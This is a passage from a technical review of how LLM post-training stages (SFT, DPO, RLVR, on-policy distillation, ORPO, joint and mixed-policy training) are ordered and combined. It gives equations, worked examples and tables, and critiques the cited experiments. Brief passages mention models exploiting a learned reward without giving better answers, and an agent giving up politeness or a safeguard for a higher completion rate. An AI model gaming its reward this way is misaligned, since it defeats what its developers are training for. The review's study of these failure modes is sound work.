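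Fu and colleagues explain this through entropy. After RL, the model's entropy was very low. SFT made it jump as the score dropped sharply. Entropy then declined slowly and levelled off after about 90 steps. In an untrained model given the same kind of SFT, entropy rose only briefly before falling steadily. They conclude that RL had reduced the model's plasticity, its capacity to learn from further training.

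I would be cautious about that conclusion, because the two stages also differed in how hard they pushed.

The SFT learning rate was five times the RL one. Joshi and colleagues found that gentler SFT can avoid most forgetting, so a lower rate might have preserved more of what the model had learned from RL. The experiment compares two orders of one SFT recipe and one RL recipe, and it doesn't separate the effect of order from that of update size.

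The KL penalty, as Fu and colleagues define it, measures distance from the original base model, so it pulls the model away from what it learned in RL as well as from the demonstrations. That makes it an unfair test of whether a constraint can make the reverse order work. A penalty anchored to the RL checkpoint would make more sense. A constraint could help, since in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024), a per-token KL penalty significantly improved continued SFT of a model that handles images and text.

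Some of the reported numbers also conflict. The five scores in the last row of the table are almost identical to those the paper reports for SFT with the KL penalty and no RL, so that row may describe the wrong model. In the paper's main results, SFT alone averages 54.3 and SFT followed by RL averages 54.5, so RL would add only 0.2 points after SFT. Limozin and colleagues measured a gain of 4.8 points from GRPO after SFT on the same base model, which is closer to the 5.2 points in the table. None of these discrepancies is big enough to explain the 15-point gap between the two orders.

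### Distillation on the student's own answers

A third kind of training complicates the choice. On-policy distillation (OPD) has a student model write an answer, then uses a teacher model to correct the student's probabilities at every token of it. SFT gives equally detailed guidance, but on text that someone else wrote. RLVR uses the student's own text, but gives only one reward for the whole answer. With $\pi_S$ for the student, $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the answer, the loss is

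$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_S}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some point, and that the student gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent while the teacher gives 40 and 60. The KL divergence there is about 0.33, and training lowers it by shifting the student towards the second token.

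In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) varied what came before and after this stage. The student was the base version of Qwen 3 4B, and the teacher was Qwen 3 14B. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

The first experiment prepared the student for distillation in two ways, SFT and RLVR. A short round of SFT on the teacher's correct solutions raised the student's peak score during distillation from 33.6 to 35.4 per cent and prevented the decline that otherwise followed. The benefit levelled off after 75 to 150 SFT steps, close to the point where the loss on held-out demonstrations stopped falling. RLVR produced a much stronger student, at 38.5 per cent, but distillation then reduced its score to 28.4 per cent, even though the student kept getting closer to the teacher in KL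 divergence.

This looks like the SRFT result, with imitation undoing reinforcement learning, but some of the damage probably came from this teacher and distillation recipe, whatever the order of the stages. The teacher scored only 42.1 per cent, so a student already at 38.5 had little to gain from it. Even a student with no preparation fell from its peak of 33.6 to 29.2 by the end of distillation.

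Preparing the teacher made a bigger difference. RLVR raised the teacher's score to about 57 per cent, and the student's peak score rose with it, to between 38.5 and 43.7 per cent depending on the teacher checkpoint. When Acikgoz and colleagues instead fine-tuned the teacher on its own correct solutions, neither model improved much. Combining an RLVR-trained teacher with a brief SFT stage for the student brought the student's final score to 43.8 per cent, but the SFT stage added only 1.6 points.

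They also compared SFT and distillation as preparation for RLVR. Both kinds of student started RLVR with similar scores. After 260 steps, the distilled students scored 38.5 to 43.1 per cent and the SFT students 33.4 to 36.8. These ranges don't overlap, although they cover different checkpoints, not repeated runs. The distilled students were still improving at the end, while the SFT students had stalled by about step 100. The best distilled checkpoint to start from was the highest-scoring one, at step 50.

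Entropy can't explain this gap. The two groups had overlapping entropy at the start of RLVR, and some SFT students with higher entropy than the distilled ones still finished lower. More plausibly, distillation helps because it corrects the model on the kind of text it will produce during RLVR. This also weakens the entropy explanation for SRFT, where a mismatch between R1's solutions and the model's own style could have caused much of the harm.

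Human annotators can't replace the teacher in distillation, since nobody can write down a probability for every possible next token. But if a developer has a suitable open model to use as the teacher, distillation needs no annotation and could replace part of SFT. The study doesn't show whether distillation would prepare a model equally well for training on human comparisons.

### Few direct swaps of SFT and DPO

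Few studies appear to have run SFT and DPO in both orders on the same data. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compares SFT alone, DPO alone and SFT followed by DPO, but not DPO followed by SFT. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes preference training after SFT as common practice for stability and performance, citing Raghavendra and colleagues. But they always ran SFT first when they used both kinds of data. Their results show that running SFT before DPO is better than skipping SFT, but not whether it is better than running SFT after DPO.

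An experiment that changes only the order of the stages is hard to design. Running DPO first on a base model runs into the cold-start problem, and fitting the reference model to the chosen responses beforehand is itself a form of SFT. The preference comparisons can also favor running SFT first if the developer sampled the responses from an SFT model.

Swapping the stages is fairer for a model that already follows instructions, and it needs no new annotation. A developer with 2,500 demonstrations and 11,190 comparisons could train an 8-billion-parameter model on both sets in each order for a few dollars of computing. The developer should tune the learning rates separately for each order. Otherwise, the stage with the larger updates may dominate whenever it runs last, as may have happened in SRFT.

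### New demonstrations for an aligned model

In practice, SFT often comes last because people fine-tune a finished chat model on new examples. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando et al., 2024) describes DPO followed by SFT as a common way to continue training aligned models.

The new demonstrations rarely cover everything that the preference stage taught. A set of 2,000 tax questions with long, confident answers contains no examples of declining a dangerous request or keeping a reply short. The SFT loss includes no term for preserving those behaviours, and the style of the tax answers may spread to other prompts. Thede and colleagues found that instruction following fell after SFT on legal data and that DPO largely reversed the fall. This is the best measurement of the damage, but it reflects the overall behaviour of a released model,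 so it can't show how much of what was lost had been learned in preference training.

How much training on a new skill harms a model's earlier skills varies a great deal. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on mathematics, web search, online customer service and instruction following, in that order.

| After training on | AIME 2026 | Search questions (NQ) | Customer service | Instruction following (IFEval) |
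|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Customer service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Learning to search barely affected mathematics, but learning customer service, which involved up to fifteen tools, wiped out the earlier gains in both mathematics and search. Both stages began with SFT on successful attempts and continued with RL, so SFT can't explain why only one was so destructive. The last stage, RL on instruction following, restored much of the search score without any search training. Evidently, the model had kept some of its search ability but stopped using it properly. The team kept the order fixed, so the table shows how later stages can affect earlier gains but not which order would be better.

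One remedy is to average the new weights with the old ones. Thomson Reuters did this with its *Thomson* models after continuing to pretrain an instruction-tuned model on up to 200 billion tokens of specialist and general text. Lower learning rates and shorter training reduced the damage, but they weakened specialist learning about as much. Training hard and then giving the new weights only a modest share of the average worked better. After the same later training, these merged models did better on both specialist and general tests. A few thousand demonstrations involve far less training, so a low learning rate may well be enough for them.

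Another option is the self-distillation that Joshi and colleagues tested. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that this can take less total time than SFT followed by a separate on-policy stage to repair the damage. It works poorly for small models that can't use an example in the prompt well, and some forgetting remains.

### What recent pipelines chose

Teams that build complete models rarely have the resources to test every order. Their reports contain useful reasoning, but they mostly describe one sequence that worked.

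*Thomson* has no separate SFT stage because of the forgetting it caused. The team started from Qwen models that already followed instructions, and put some instruction data, along with documents rewritten as tasks, into the continued pretraining. DPO came next, as a cheaper way than RL to teach output formats and similar conventions, and RL came last. The DPO loss included an imitation term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x, y_w)$$

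The weight $\alpha_c$ depends on the dataset $c$. It is large where the answer must match a known fact or a strict format, and small or zero for things like style and refusals, where many answers would do. The extra term also keeps the chosen response from becoming less probable, which can happen with DPO alone. The first of two DPO stages improved reasoning by 5.1 per cent and safety and values by 4.5 per cent, while coding fell by 2.9 per cent and writing by 3.3 per cent. So the model still learned a good deal by imitation before and during DPO, and it could skip a separate imitation stage partly because Qwen's developers had already done one.

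In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter base model with SFT on 9 million examples. They then ran six RL stages for reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and finished with RL on a learned preference reward. They ordered the stages largely by how easily a model could exploit the reward by scoring well without giving better answers. The preference reward went last because it is the easiest to exploit. Instruction following ran early, even though a language model judged it, because the base behaviour was already close to the target and left little to exploit.

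The final stage raised the win rate on difficult chat prompts from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent and on creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0. The other benchmarks the team monitored changed by no more than 1.3 points. This is some evidence that preference training need not undo reasoning, although an earlier trial with unfiltered prompts noticeably harmed coding and instruction following. Chang and colleagues note that their order of stages doesn't protect earlier gains, since every stage updates the same weights, and that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full ablations.

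Zyphra made a similar choice for a smaller model. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) followed SFT with 1,480 steps of RL on mathematics, puzzles and code, then 384 steps on chat and instruction following. They wanted to get as much ability as possible from checkable rewards before introducing preferences. In the instruction-following part of the last stage, an answer that broke an explicit instruction scored zero, whatever score the reward model gave it. The report has no ablations of individual stages, and its best mathematics scores come from the checkpoint before the preference stage, so they don't measure whether that stage did any harm.

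*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends the opposite for agents that act on websites: SFT, then DPO, then RL on the task. It argues that the model must learn taste and safety before RL starts, or it will give up politeness or a safeguard for a slightly higher completion rate.

The disagreement is partly about method. Rufus-Air and ZAYA1 use a reward model to score new answers, so RL can produce answers that exploit its errors. *Thomson*, the guide, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 all run DPO on stored pairs before RL. DPO on stored pairs has no live reward model to exploit, so the main argument for putting preference training last is weaker. The guide's warning still applies to any pipeline that ends with RL on a task, and none of these reports resolves the question with a controlled comparison of the two orders. A developer who runs DPO early should test refusals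 and tone again after the final stage, and keep some preference comparisons in reserve in case either has worsened.

### Choosing an order for three starting points

A base model should go through SFT first. The cold-start experiments and SRFT both support this order, and the distillation study suggests that a short SFT stage can be enough to prepare the model for on-policy training. If the developer uses DPO, human comparisons come next. If the plan includes both RLVR and a learned reward model, the safer default is to leave the reward model until last, though this advice is based on engineering judgment.

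**An instruction-tuned model** has already been through SFT, so the developer can often start by collecting comparisons and use the released model as the reference. It helps to sample answers to a few hundred prompts first. If the model usually produces something acceptable, new demonstrations may add little, and most of the budget can go to comparisons. If it fails at a particular format or task, the developer can buy demonstrations for only that format or task and add them to DPO through an imitation term, as in *Thomson*. The splits that Raghavendra and colleagues recommend don't apply directly, since all their models started without SFT.

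An aligned model that needs a new skill may not need SFT if it sometimes succeeds already, because RL or comparisons can build on those successes. If it never succeeds, it needs some imitation first, with a low learning rate or self-distillation. A preference stage should follow to repair whatever tests show has gotten worse. The developer should budget for that repair from the start, because the original comparisons usually belong to the company that made the model. Holding back \$2,000 of a \$10,000 budget would pay for about 2,985 new comparisons at \$0.67 each.

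## Training on both kinds of data at once

In either order, the second stage trains on a loss that no longer includes the data from the first, and only DPO's reference model keeps some link to it. Joint training keeps both kinds of data in use to the end. In its simplest form, the developer minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

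The model trains only on demonstrations when $\lambda$ is 0 and only on comparisons when $\lambda$ is 1. The SFT share $r$ determines what data the developer buys, whereas $\lambda$ is a training setting that takes only computing time to change.

Equal weights don't give the two losses equal influence. Suppose a demonstration and a chosen response are both 200 tokens long and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response with a strength of 0.05 ($\beta$ times the starting weight of 0.5). SFT pushes up the log-probability of the demonstration with a strength of 1 if the software sums the loss over all the tokens, but only 0.005 if it averages the loss, which is the usual choice. With equal weights ($\lambda$ = 0.5), SFT is either 20 times as strong as DPO or a tenth as strong. A developer therefore needs to check how the software calculates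 the loss before copying a weight from a paper.

The sum is also slow to compute. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that training on it took up to 58 per cent longer than sequential training on an 8-billion-parameter model. On a 1-billion-parameter model, it also raised GPU use by more than 35 per cent. They attribute this to having both calculations in memory at once. Software can avoid that by processing one loss, storing its gradient and then processing the other. The extra time is harder to avoid when every update processes two batches.

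### Two ways of alternating

Fernando and colleagues propose two cheaper methods that update the model on one loss at a time. The first, ALRIGHT, chooses at random:

1. Set $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
2. At each step, pick DPO with probability $\lambda$ and SFT with probability $1-\lambda$.
3. Draw a batch of the matching data and update the model on that loss alone.

On average, the updates follow the weighted sum. The choice of $\lambda$ also determines how often the model sees each dataset. With 2,500 demonstrations, 11,190 comparisons and equal batch sizes, the model would go through the demonstrations about four and a half times for each pass over the comparisons at $\lambda$ = 0.5. Going through both at the same rate would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.82.

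The second method, MAXRIGHT, trains on whichever loss is further from its optimum:

1. Train one model on each loss alone and record the lowest value it reaches.
2. During the joint run, subtract these values from the current losses. Multiply the DPO gap by $\lambda$ and the SFT gap by $1-\lambda$.
3. Update the model on the loss with the larger result, then measure again.

For example, suppose the DPO loss is 0.60 and its best value is 0.45, while the SFT loss is 1.30 and its best value is 1.20. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10. At $\lambda$ = 0.5 the weighted gaps are 0.075 and 0.05, so the next update uses comparisons. At $\lambda$ = 0.25 the weighted gaps are 0.0375 and 0.075, so the next update uses demonstrations.

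Measuring both losses at every step takes time, so Fernando and colleagues did it every tenth step in their main experiments. Between measurements, they updated only the gap for the loss in use. When they measured only every 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the two objectives. MAXRIGHT also needs the two extra training runs in step 1, although a developer can reuse their results for every value of $\lambda$.

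Both methods cost about as much as sequential training for the joint run itself.

### What the theorems prove

Fernando and colleagues measure success by the gap between the weighted loss a method reaches and the lowest weighted loss possible:

$$G_\lambda(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}(\theta')$$

Their first theorem concerns DPO for $T$ steps followed by SFT for $T$ steps. It establishes that some datasets exist for which the expected gap stays above a positive constant, however large $T$ becomes and whatever the value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The second theorem covers ALRIGHT with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. For any datasets that meet the same assumptions, the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

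$$\frac{\log T}{\sqrt{T}}$$

This expression is 0.46 after 100 steps, 0.09 after 10,000 and 0.014 after a million.

The proof of the first theorem uses a model with one parameter, $\theta$, and trains it on one comparison and one demonstration. Lowering $\theta$ makes the chosen response more likely, and raising it makes the demonstration more likely. With equal weights, the best compromise is at $\theta$ = −5. A long enough run of DPO takes $\theta$ below −10. An equally long run of SFT then raises it above 0, where the gap is about a quarter or more.

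But SFT passes through −5 on its way from −10 to 0, and a developer who stopped the second stage there would have the best compromise, or something very close to it, from sequential training. The example therefore rules out running the second stage for as long as the first, but not training in two stages. With more parameters, there may be no such stopping point. Fernando and colleagues also give a two-parameter illustration in which sequential training misses a region that is good for both losses.

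The theorem is narrower than its usual summary, that sequential training is suboptimal. It shows that some pair of datasets conflicts in this way, but not that a typical pair does. It also treats the language model as a softmax over fixed features, which is accurate for a real model only when training changes just the output layer. In that case both losses are convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

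The theorem also analyses DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order. It does not cover SFT followed by DPO, though a similar argument probably works there, since DPO in the one-parameter example would keep lowering $\theta$ for as long as it ran.

Fernando and colleagues matched prompts from their SFT and preference datasets by similarity to see whether real data conflicts. The closest matches mostly shared a sentence structure but differed in meaning. For some of them, the demonstration and the chosen response had almost nothing in common. This might indicate inconsistent labels, but two prompts with different meanings ought to have different answers.

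### The Llama 3 experiment

The main experiment used 24,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 and 6,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, in which people chose the better response. Current prices favor this combination of synthetic demonstrations and human comparisons. Fernando and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA for four epochs. The sequential runs divided the epochs between SFT and DPO, and the joint runs used the corresponding values of $\lambda$.

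GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers with the chosen responses in the HH-RLHF test set. The table gives the win rates, followed by scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Method | Win rate, mostly SFT (3:1 or $\lambda$ = 0.25) | Win rate, equal (2:2 or 0.5) | Win rate, mostly DPO (1:3 or 0.75) | MMLU, same three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 73.2, 72.8, 72.7 |
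| Weighted sum | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 73.5, 73.4, 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 74.7, 72.7, 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 72.4, 73.4, 74.2 |

The sequential runs in the table did SFT first and DPO second, which is the order developers normally use. They don't test the theorem, which covers DPO followed by SFT.

A gain of 20 to 31 points in the win rate is very large. The MMLU results are less clear. ALRIGHT beat sequential training by 1.5 and 2.8 points at two settings and fell slightly behind at the third. MAXRIGHT won at two settings and lost at one. With a single score for each setting, differences of this size could be due to chance.

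The sample answers suggest that the large gain came from keeping the style and quality of the demonstrations. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model replied "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm," then pretended to take a worm out of a container. The jointly trained models gave orderly lists of fishing equipment. HH-RLHF consists of casual conversation, and some of its chosen responses are poor, such as one about teaching children to cooperate that recommends punishing those who don't. GPT-4 had written the demonstrations and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results, so a model that kept the style of the demonstrations had an advantage.

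The win rate may therefore mostly measure how much of its SFT a model retained. This fits a smaller experiment with Pythia 1B, again with SFT first. The sequential runs got closer than ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT to the best possible DPO loss but generally ended with a worse balance between the two losses. When the team reversed the order, the sequential models leaned towards SFT even after five epochs of DPO and only one of SFT. In both orders, sequential training favored whichever loss came last. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments can't show whether people would prefer the jointly trained models.

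The sequential baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Both losses used a learning rate of 0.00005, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues gave DPO a tenth of the SFT rate. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a gentler second stage might have preserved much more of what the model learned in the first. The joint runs also had a rule for stopping once they reached a good balance. The sequential runs had no such rule, which is also what sequential training is missing in the one-parameter example.

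Joint training still required an SFT model because DPO measures change relative to a reference model. Fernando and colleagues trained that reference model for four epochs on the same 24,000 demonstrations.

A developer who sees this result in practice should look at the comparisons before changing the training method. If the chosen responses are much worse than the demonstrations, it may be better to collect comparisons between answers from the SFT model. Both responses would then be in roughly the style the developer wants, and DPO would be less likely to move the model away from it.

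### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, go further and use neither a separate SFT stage nor a reference model. They started from their finding that SFT of a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF also made the rejected responses more likely, sometimes even more likely than the chosen ones. The two kinds of response share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, and the SFT loss doesn't penalize the rejected one.

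ORPO adds a mild penalty. It uses the geometric average of the token probabilities in a response, written $P_\theta(y \mid x)$, so that long responses don't automatically look improbable. The odds of a response are

$$\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

and the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda_{\text{OR}} \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

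The first term is SFT on the chosen response. The second term shrinks as the model favors the chosen response more strongly, and $\lambda_{\text{OR}}$ sets its weight.

Suppose the average token probability is 0.2 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one:

- The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.1/0.9 = 0.111, so the odds ratio is 2.25.
- The function $\sigma$ turns the logarithm of 2.25 into 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.
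- The preference term is −log 0.69, or about 0.37.
- The SFT term is −log 0.2, or about 1.61.

With $\lambda_{\text{OR}}$ at 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for their Mistral models, the total is about 1.65. In this example, the loss pushes the chosen response up about 30 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. DPO pushes equally hard in both directions. ORPO is therefore best seen as SFT with a small correction, and the quality of the chosen responses matters a great deal.

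ORPO has no reference model, so it runs each pair through one network instead of two, which halves the number of forward passes. But it needs both a chosen and a rejected response for every prompt. A developer who has bought 2,500 separate demonstrations can't use them in the ORPO loss without finding a worse answer to each prompt. A weak model could write those answers cheaply, but the model being trained might then learn little from the contrast beyond how to tell the two writers apart.

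A developer who commits to ORPO from the start doesn't have to decide what share of the budget to spend on SFT data. The whole \$10,000 buys about 14,900 comparisons at \$0.67 each. But the responses being compared must exist before training begins, so they can't come from the developer's own SFT model. If neither response in a pair is good enough to imitate, ORPO will still train the model to imitate the better one.

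### How ORPO compares with two stages

Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with DPO run after one epoch of SFT on the chosen responses. They used a reward model trained on the same dataset to determine which method's responses were better.

| Model | ORPO's win rate over SFT and DPO, HH-RLHF | ORPO's win rate over SFT and DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT 350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
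| OPT 1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

The HH-RLHF column is more relevant here because people chose the preferred responses. ORPO lost at the smallest model size, tied at the next and won clearly at the largest. Three small models are too few to establish that its advantage keeps growing with size.

The evidence from larger models is harder to use. With Llama 2 7B, the sequential baseline produced outputs that Hong and colleagues couldn't evaluate at all. They present this as support for ORPO, but the baseline more likely had unsuitable settings, since other teams had trained 7-billion-parameter models successfully with SFT and DPO. Their best Mistral model scored 91.4 per cent on the chat test AlpacaEval, against 90.6 for Zephyr, which had been through both stages. The standard error of each score was about 1 point, so this is a tie, but still a respectable result for a model trained for one epoch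 on UltraFeedback alone.

Models trained with ORPO also gave more similar answers to the same prompt than models trained with SFT and DPO. The difference was large for the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 and small for Llama 2. This could be a disadvantage if reinforcement learning follows, because GRPO learns from differences between answers.

*From SFT to RL* compares DPO and ORPO starting from SFT checkpoints, so it doesn't test ORPO as a replacement for SFT. DPO overtook ORPO as SFT grew longer. Moving from one epoch of SFT to five improved the main score by 34.9 per cent after DPO but by only 14.5 per cent after ORPO, which suggests that ORPO suits a model with little SFT better than one with more.

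*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* doesn't list a joint run among its comparisons of SFT and DPO. Each of its preference pairs contains the correct or reference answer and a worse one, so a joint run would have needed no new annotation.

### DPO with a likelihood term

A less drastic option, used in *Thomson*, is to keep DPO and its reference model but add some imitation of the chosen response to the loss. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) uses the same form of loss, with a single weight, to stabilize training.

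*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example of how DPO can fail without an SFT term. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: the chosen one, the rejected one and a third that appears nowhere in the data. A model that gives them probabilities of 20, 0 and 80 per cent has a DPO loss of zero because it never gives the rejected answer, even though it usually gives the one missing from the data. Its SFT loss is −log 0.2, about 1.61, and would reach zero only if the chosen answer had all the probability.

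The same gap in DPO appeared in the cold-start experiments, where comparisons between two worked solutions may have done little to discourage a bare answer. A likelihood term would address it directly. But when both answers in a pair are poor, the term trains the model to imitate a poor answer, as SFT on the chosen responses does, so it makes sense to give the term a small weight or apply it only to responses worth imitating.

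*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), describes contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which also adds a likelihood term but drops the reference model. Its developers used it for translation. Automatic evaluators scored three translations of each sentence, from GPT-4, a specialist model and a person. The best became the chosen response and the worst became the rejected one, so a human translation could be chosen or rejected.

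Another method in the survey, RRHF, works with annotators' rankings like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. It compares every pair of responses in a ranking and penalizes the model for giving the lower-ranked one a higher average log-probability. It also adds SFT, but only on the top-ranked response.

### Converting demonstrations into preference data

ORPO and the likelihood term extract demonstrations from comparisons. *UFT* (2024) goes the other way and treats demonstrations as preference data. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues explain, it gives every response a score $r$ and trains the model to match it:

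$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UFT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\rho_\theta$, the log-ratio from the DPO loss, measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. Demonstrations get the highest possible score, and annotators, a reward model or a language model score the other responses. The developer can then shuffle all the responses together and train on them in one run.

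Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. A demonstration has a score of 1, so its target log-ratio is 10. A mediocre response with a score of 0.3 has a target of 3. If that response's log-ratio has reached 4, training lowers it. Ordinary SFT has no such target, so it would keep making the response more likely.

The formula requires a numerical score for each response, which changes what data the developer has to buy. Rated datasets such as HelpSteer include these scores, but a human comparison records only which of two responses is better, not by how much. With plain comparisons, the developer would have to train a reward model first or use a pairwise version of the loss. If scores run from 0 to 1, the worst response has a target log-ratio of 0, so training would leave it as likely as it was at the start. The developer would need negative scores to make it less likely.

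Giving every demonstration the top score assumes that they are all excellent. That may be reasonable for answers from screened experts, but it is less reasonable for cheap demonstrations, some of which would probably rank below the chosen responses in the comparisons.

The survey also describes PAFT, which trains one copy of the base model with SFT and another with DPO in parallel, then merges the weight changes. DPO tends to change relatively few weights and SFT many, so the two sets of changes can interfere. PAFT reduces this interference by adding a penalty to SFT that favors leaving most weights unchanged. A developer who buys more demonstrations can retrain the SFT copy alone, but DPO has to start from a base model, where Raghavendra and colleagues found it weakest.

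### Blending demonstrations into reinforcement learning

A larger group of recent methods combines demonstrations with RLVR. The reasoning behind these mixed-policy methods is that reinforcement learning gets no signal from problems the model can't solve, while demonstrations can show it how. Limozin and colleagues examined five of them:

- LUFFY adds the demonstrator's solutions to the group of answers that GRPO scores, and reweights them to allow for their different source.
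- ReLIFT alternates between the two kinds of training, using SFT for problems that the model fails during reinforcement learning.
- SRFT adds the SFT and reinforcement learning losses within each batch and adjusts their weights according to the model's entropy.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of a demonstration and has it write the rest.
- HPT uses SFT on a problem when all the model's attempts fail, and GRPO otherwise.

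Their developers reported better results than with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues traced much of this advantage to two software bugs that had weakened the SFT baselines.

The first was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch is too large for the GPU's memory, the software splits it into smaller pieces, adds up their gradients and updates the model. If the developer also kept the optimizer (the part that calculates the updates) in ordinary computer memory, only the first piece's gradient reached it. If a batch was split into eight pieces, the model would have learned from only an eighth of the data.

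The second bug was that some training programs averaged the loss within each piece of the batch, then averaged those averages. If one piece has 1,000 response tokens and another has 4,000, each token in the first counts four times as much as each token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, then measured SFT on Qwen 2.5 Math 7B across six benchmarks:

| SFT software | Average score |
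|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate program without either bug | 53.8 |

The last two rows agree, which is strong evidence that the team found the real cause. The mixed-policy methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the more serious bug had hurt only the methods they were compared with.

SRFT's baseline had a different problem, an SFT learning rate one-tenth of that used by LUFFY and ReLIFT. Limozin and colleagues got an SFT score of 48.3 with SRFT's settings and 53.8 at the higher rate. This is also a reason for some caution about Fu and colleagues' experiment on the order of the stages, which came from the same project.

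### The corrected comparison

The next table compares the corrected two-stage pipeline with the mixed-policy methods. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT and took the scores for the other three methods from those methods' papers. The middle column covers science and general knowledge, which were not in the training data.

| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
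|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

In mathematics, two-stage training beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and by 22.2 on Llama, but SRFT beat two-stage training by 2.6 points on the other subjects. In the rerun on Qwen, LUFFY scored below the 50.1 its developers had reported, but even that score would have left it well behind two-stage training.

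Because the two-stage pipeline's extra SFT stage might seem to give it an unfair amount of training, Limozin and colleagues tested a version with 50 steps of GRPO instead of 500. This version still averaged 55.6 in mathematics on Qwen and used about 55 per cent of LUFFY's compute and 41 per cent of ReLIFT's.

The Llama results look like another cold start. Llama had previously been trained on much less mathematics than Qwen, so it rarely solved a problem at first. After SFT, it began GRPO with about 60 per cent of the possible reward. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30 per cent in 500 steps. Although demonstrations were available throughout, much of the training under both methods went to attempts that received no reward.

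The comparison covers only models trained on mathematics problems. Limozin and colleagues didn't try adding a mixed-policy stage after proper SFT, and that combination might still help. They also couldn't confirm the exact SFT settings used in ReLIFT and HPT.

The bugs may have affected other research on the two stages. *From SFT to RL* used TRL, a library that the DeepSpeed bug affects, and split its batches into eight pieces. If it also kept the optimizer outside the GPU, its SFT models would have learned much less per epoch than intended, which might help explain why five epochs worked better than one. Fernando and colleagues used OpenRLHF, which had the averaging bug, but they used it for both their joint and sequential runs, so a bug would be less likely to have favored either approach.

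### Why human preferences need their own test

The corrected comparison is good evidence for doing SFT before RLVR, but it is much weaker evidence about training on demonstrations and human comparisons together, because the main reason the mixed-policy methods struggled doesn't apply there. DPO doesn't depend on the model's own attempts, so the model has something to learn from at the first step, even if it learns slowly without SFT.

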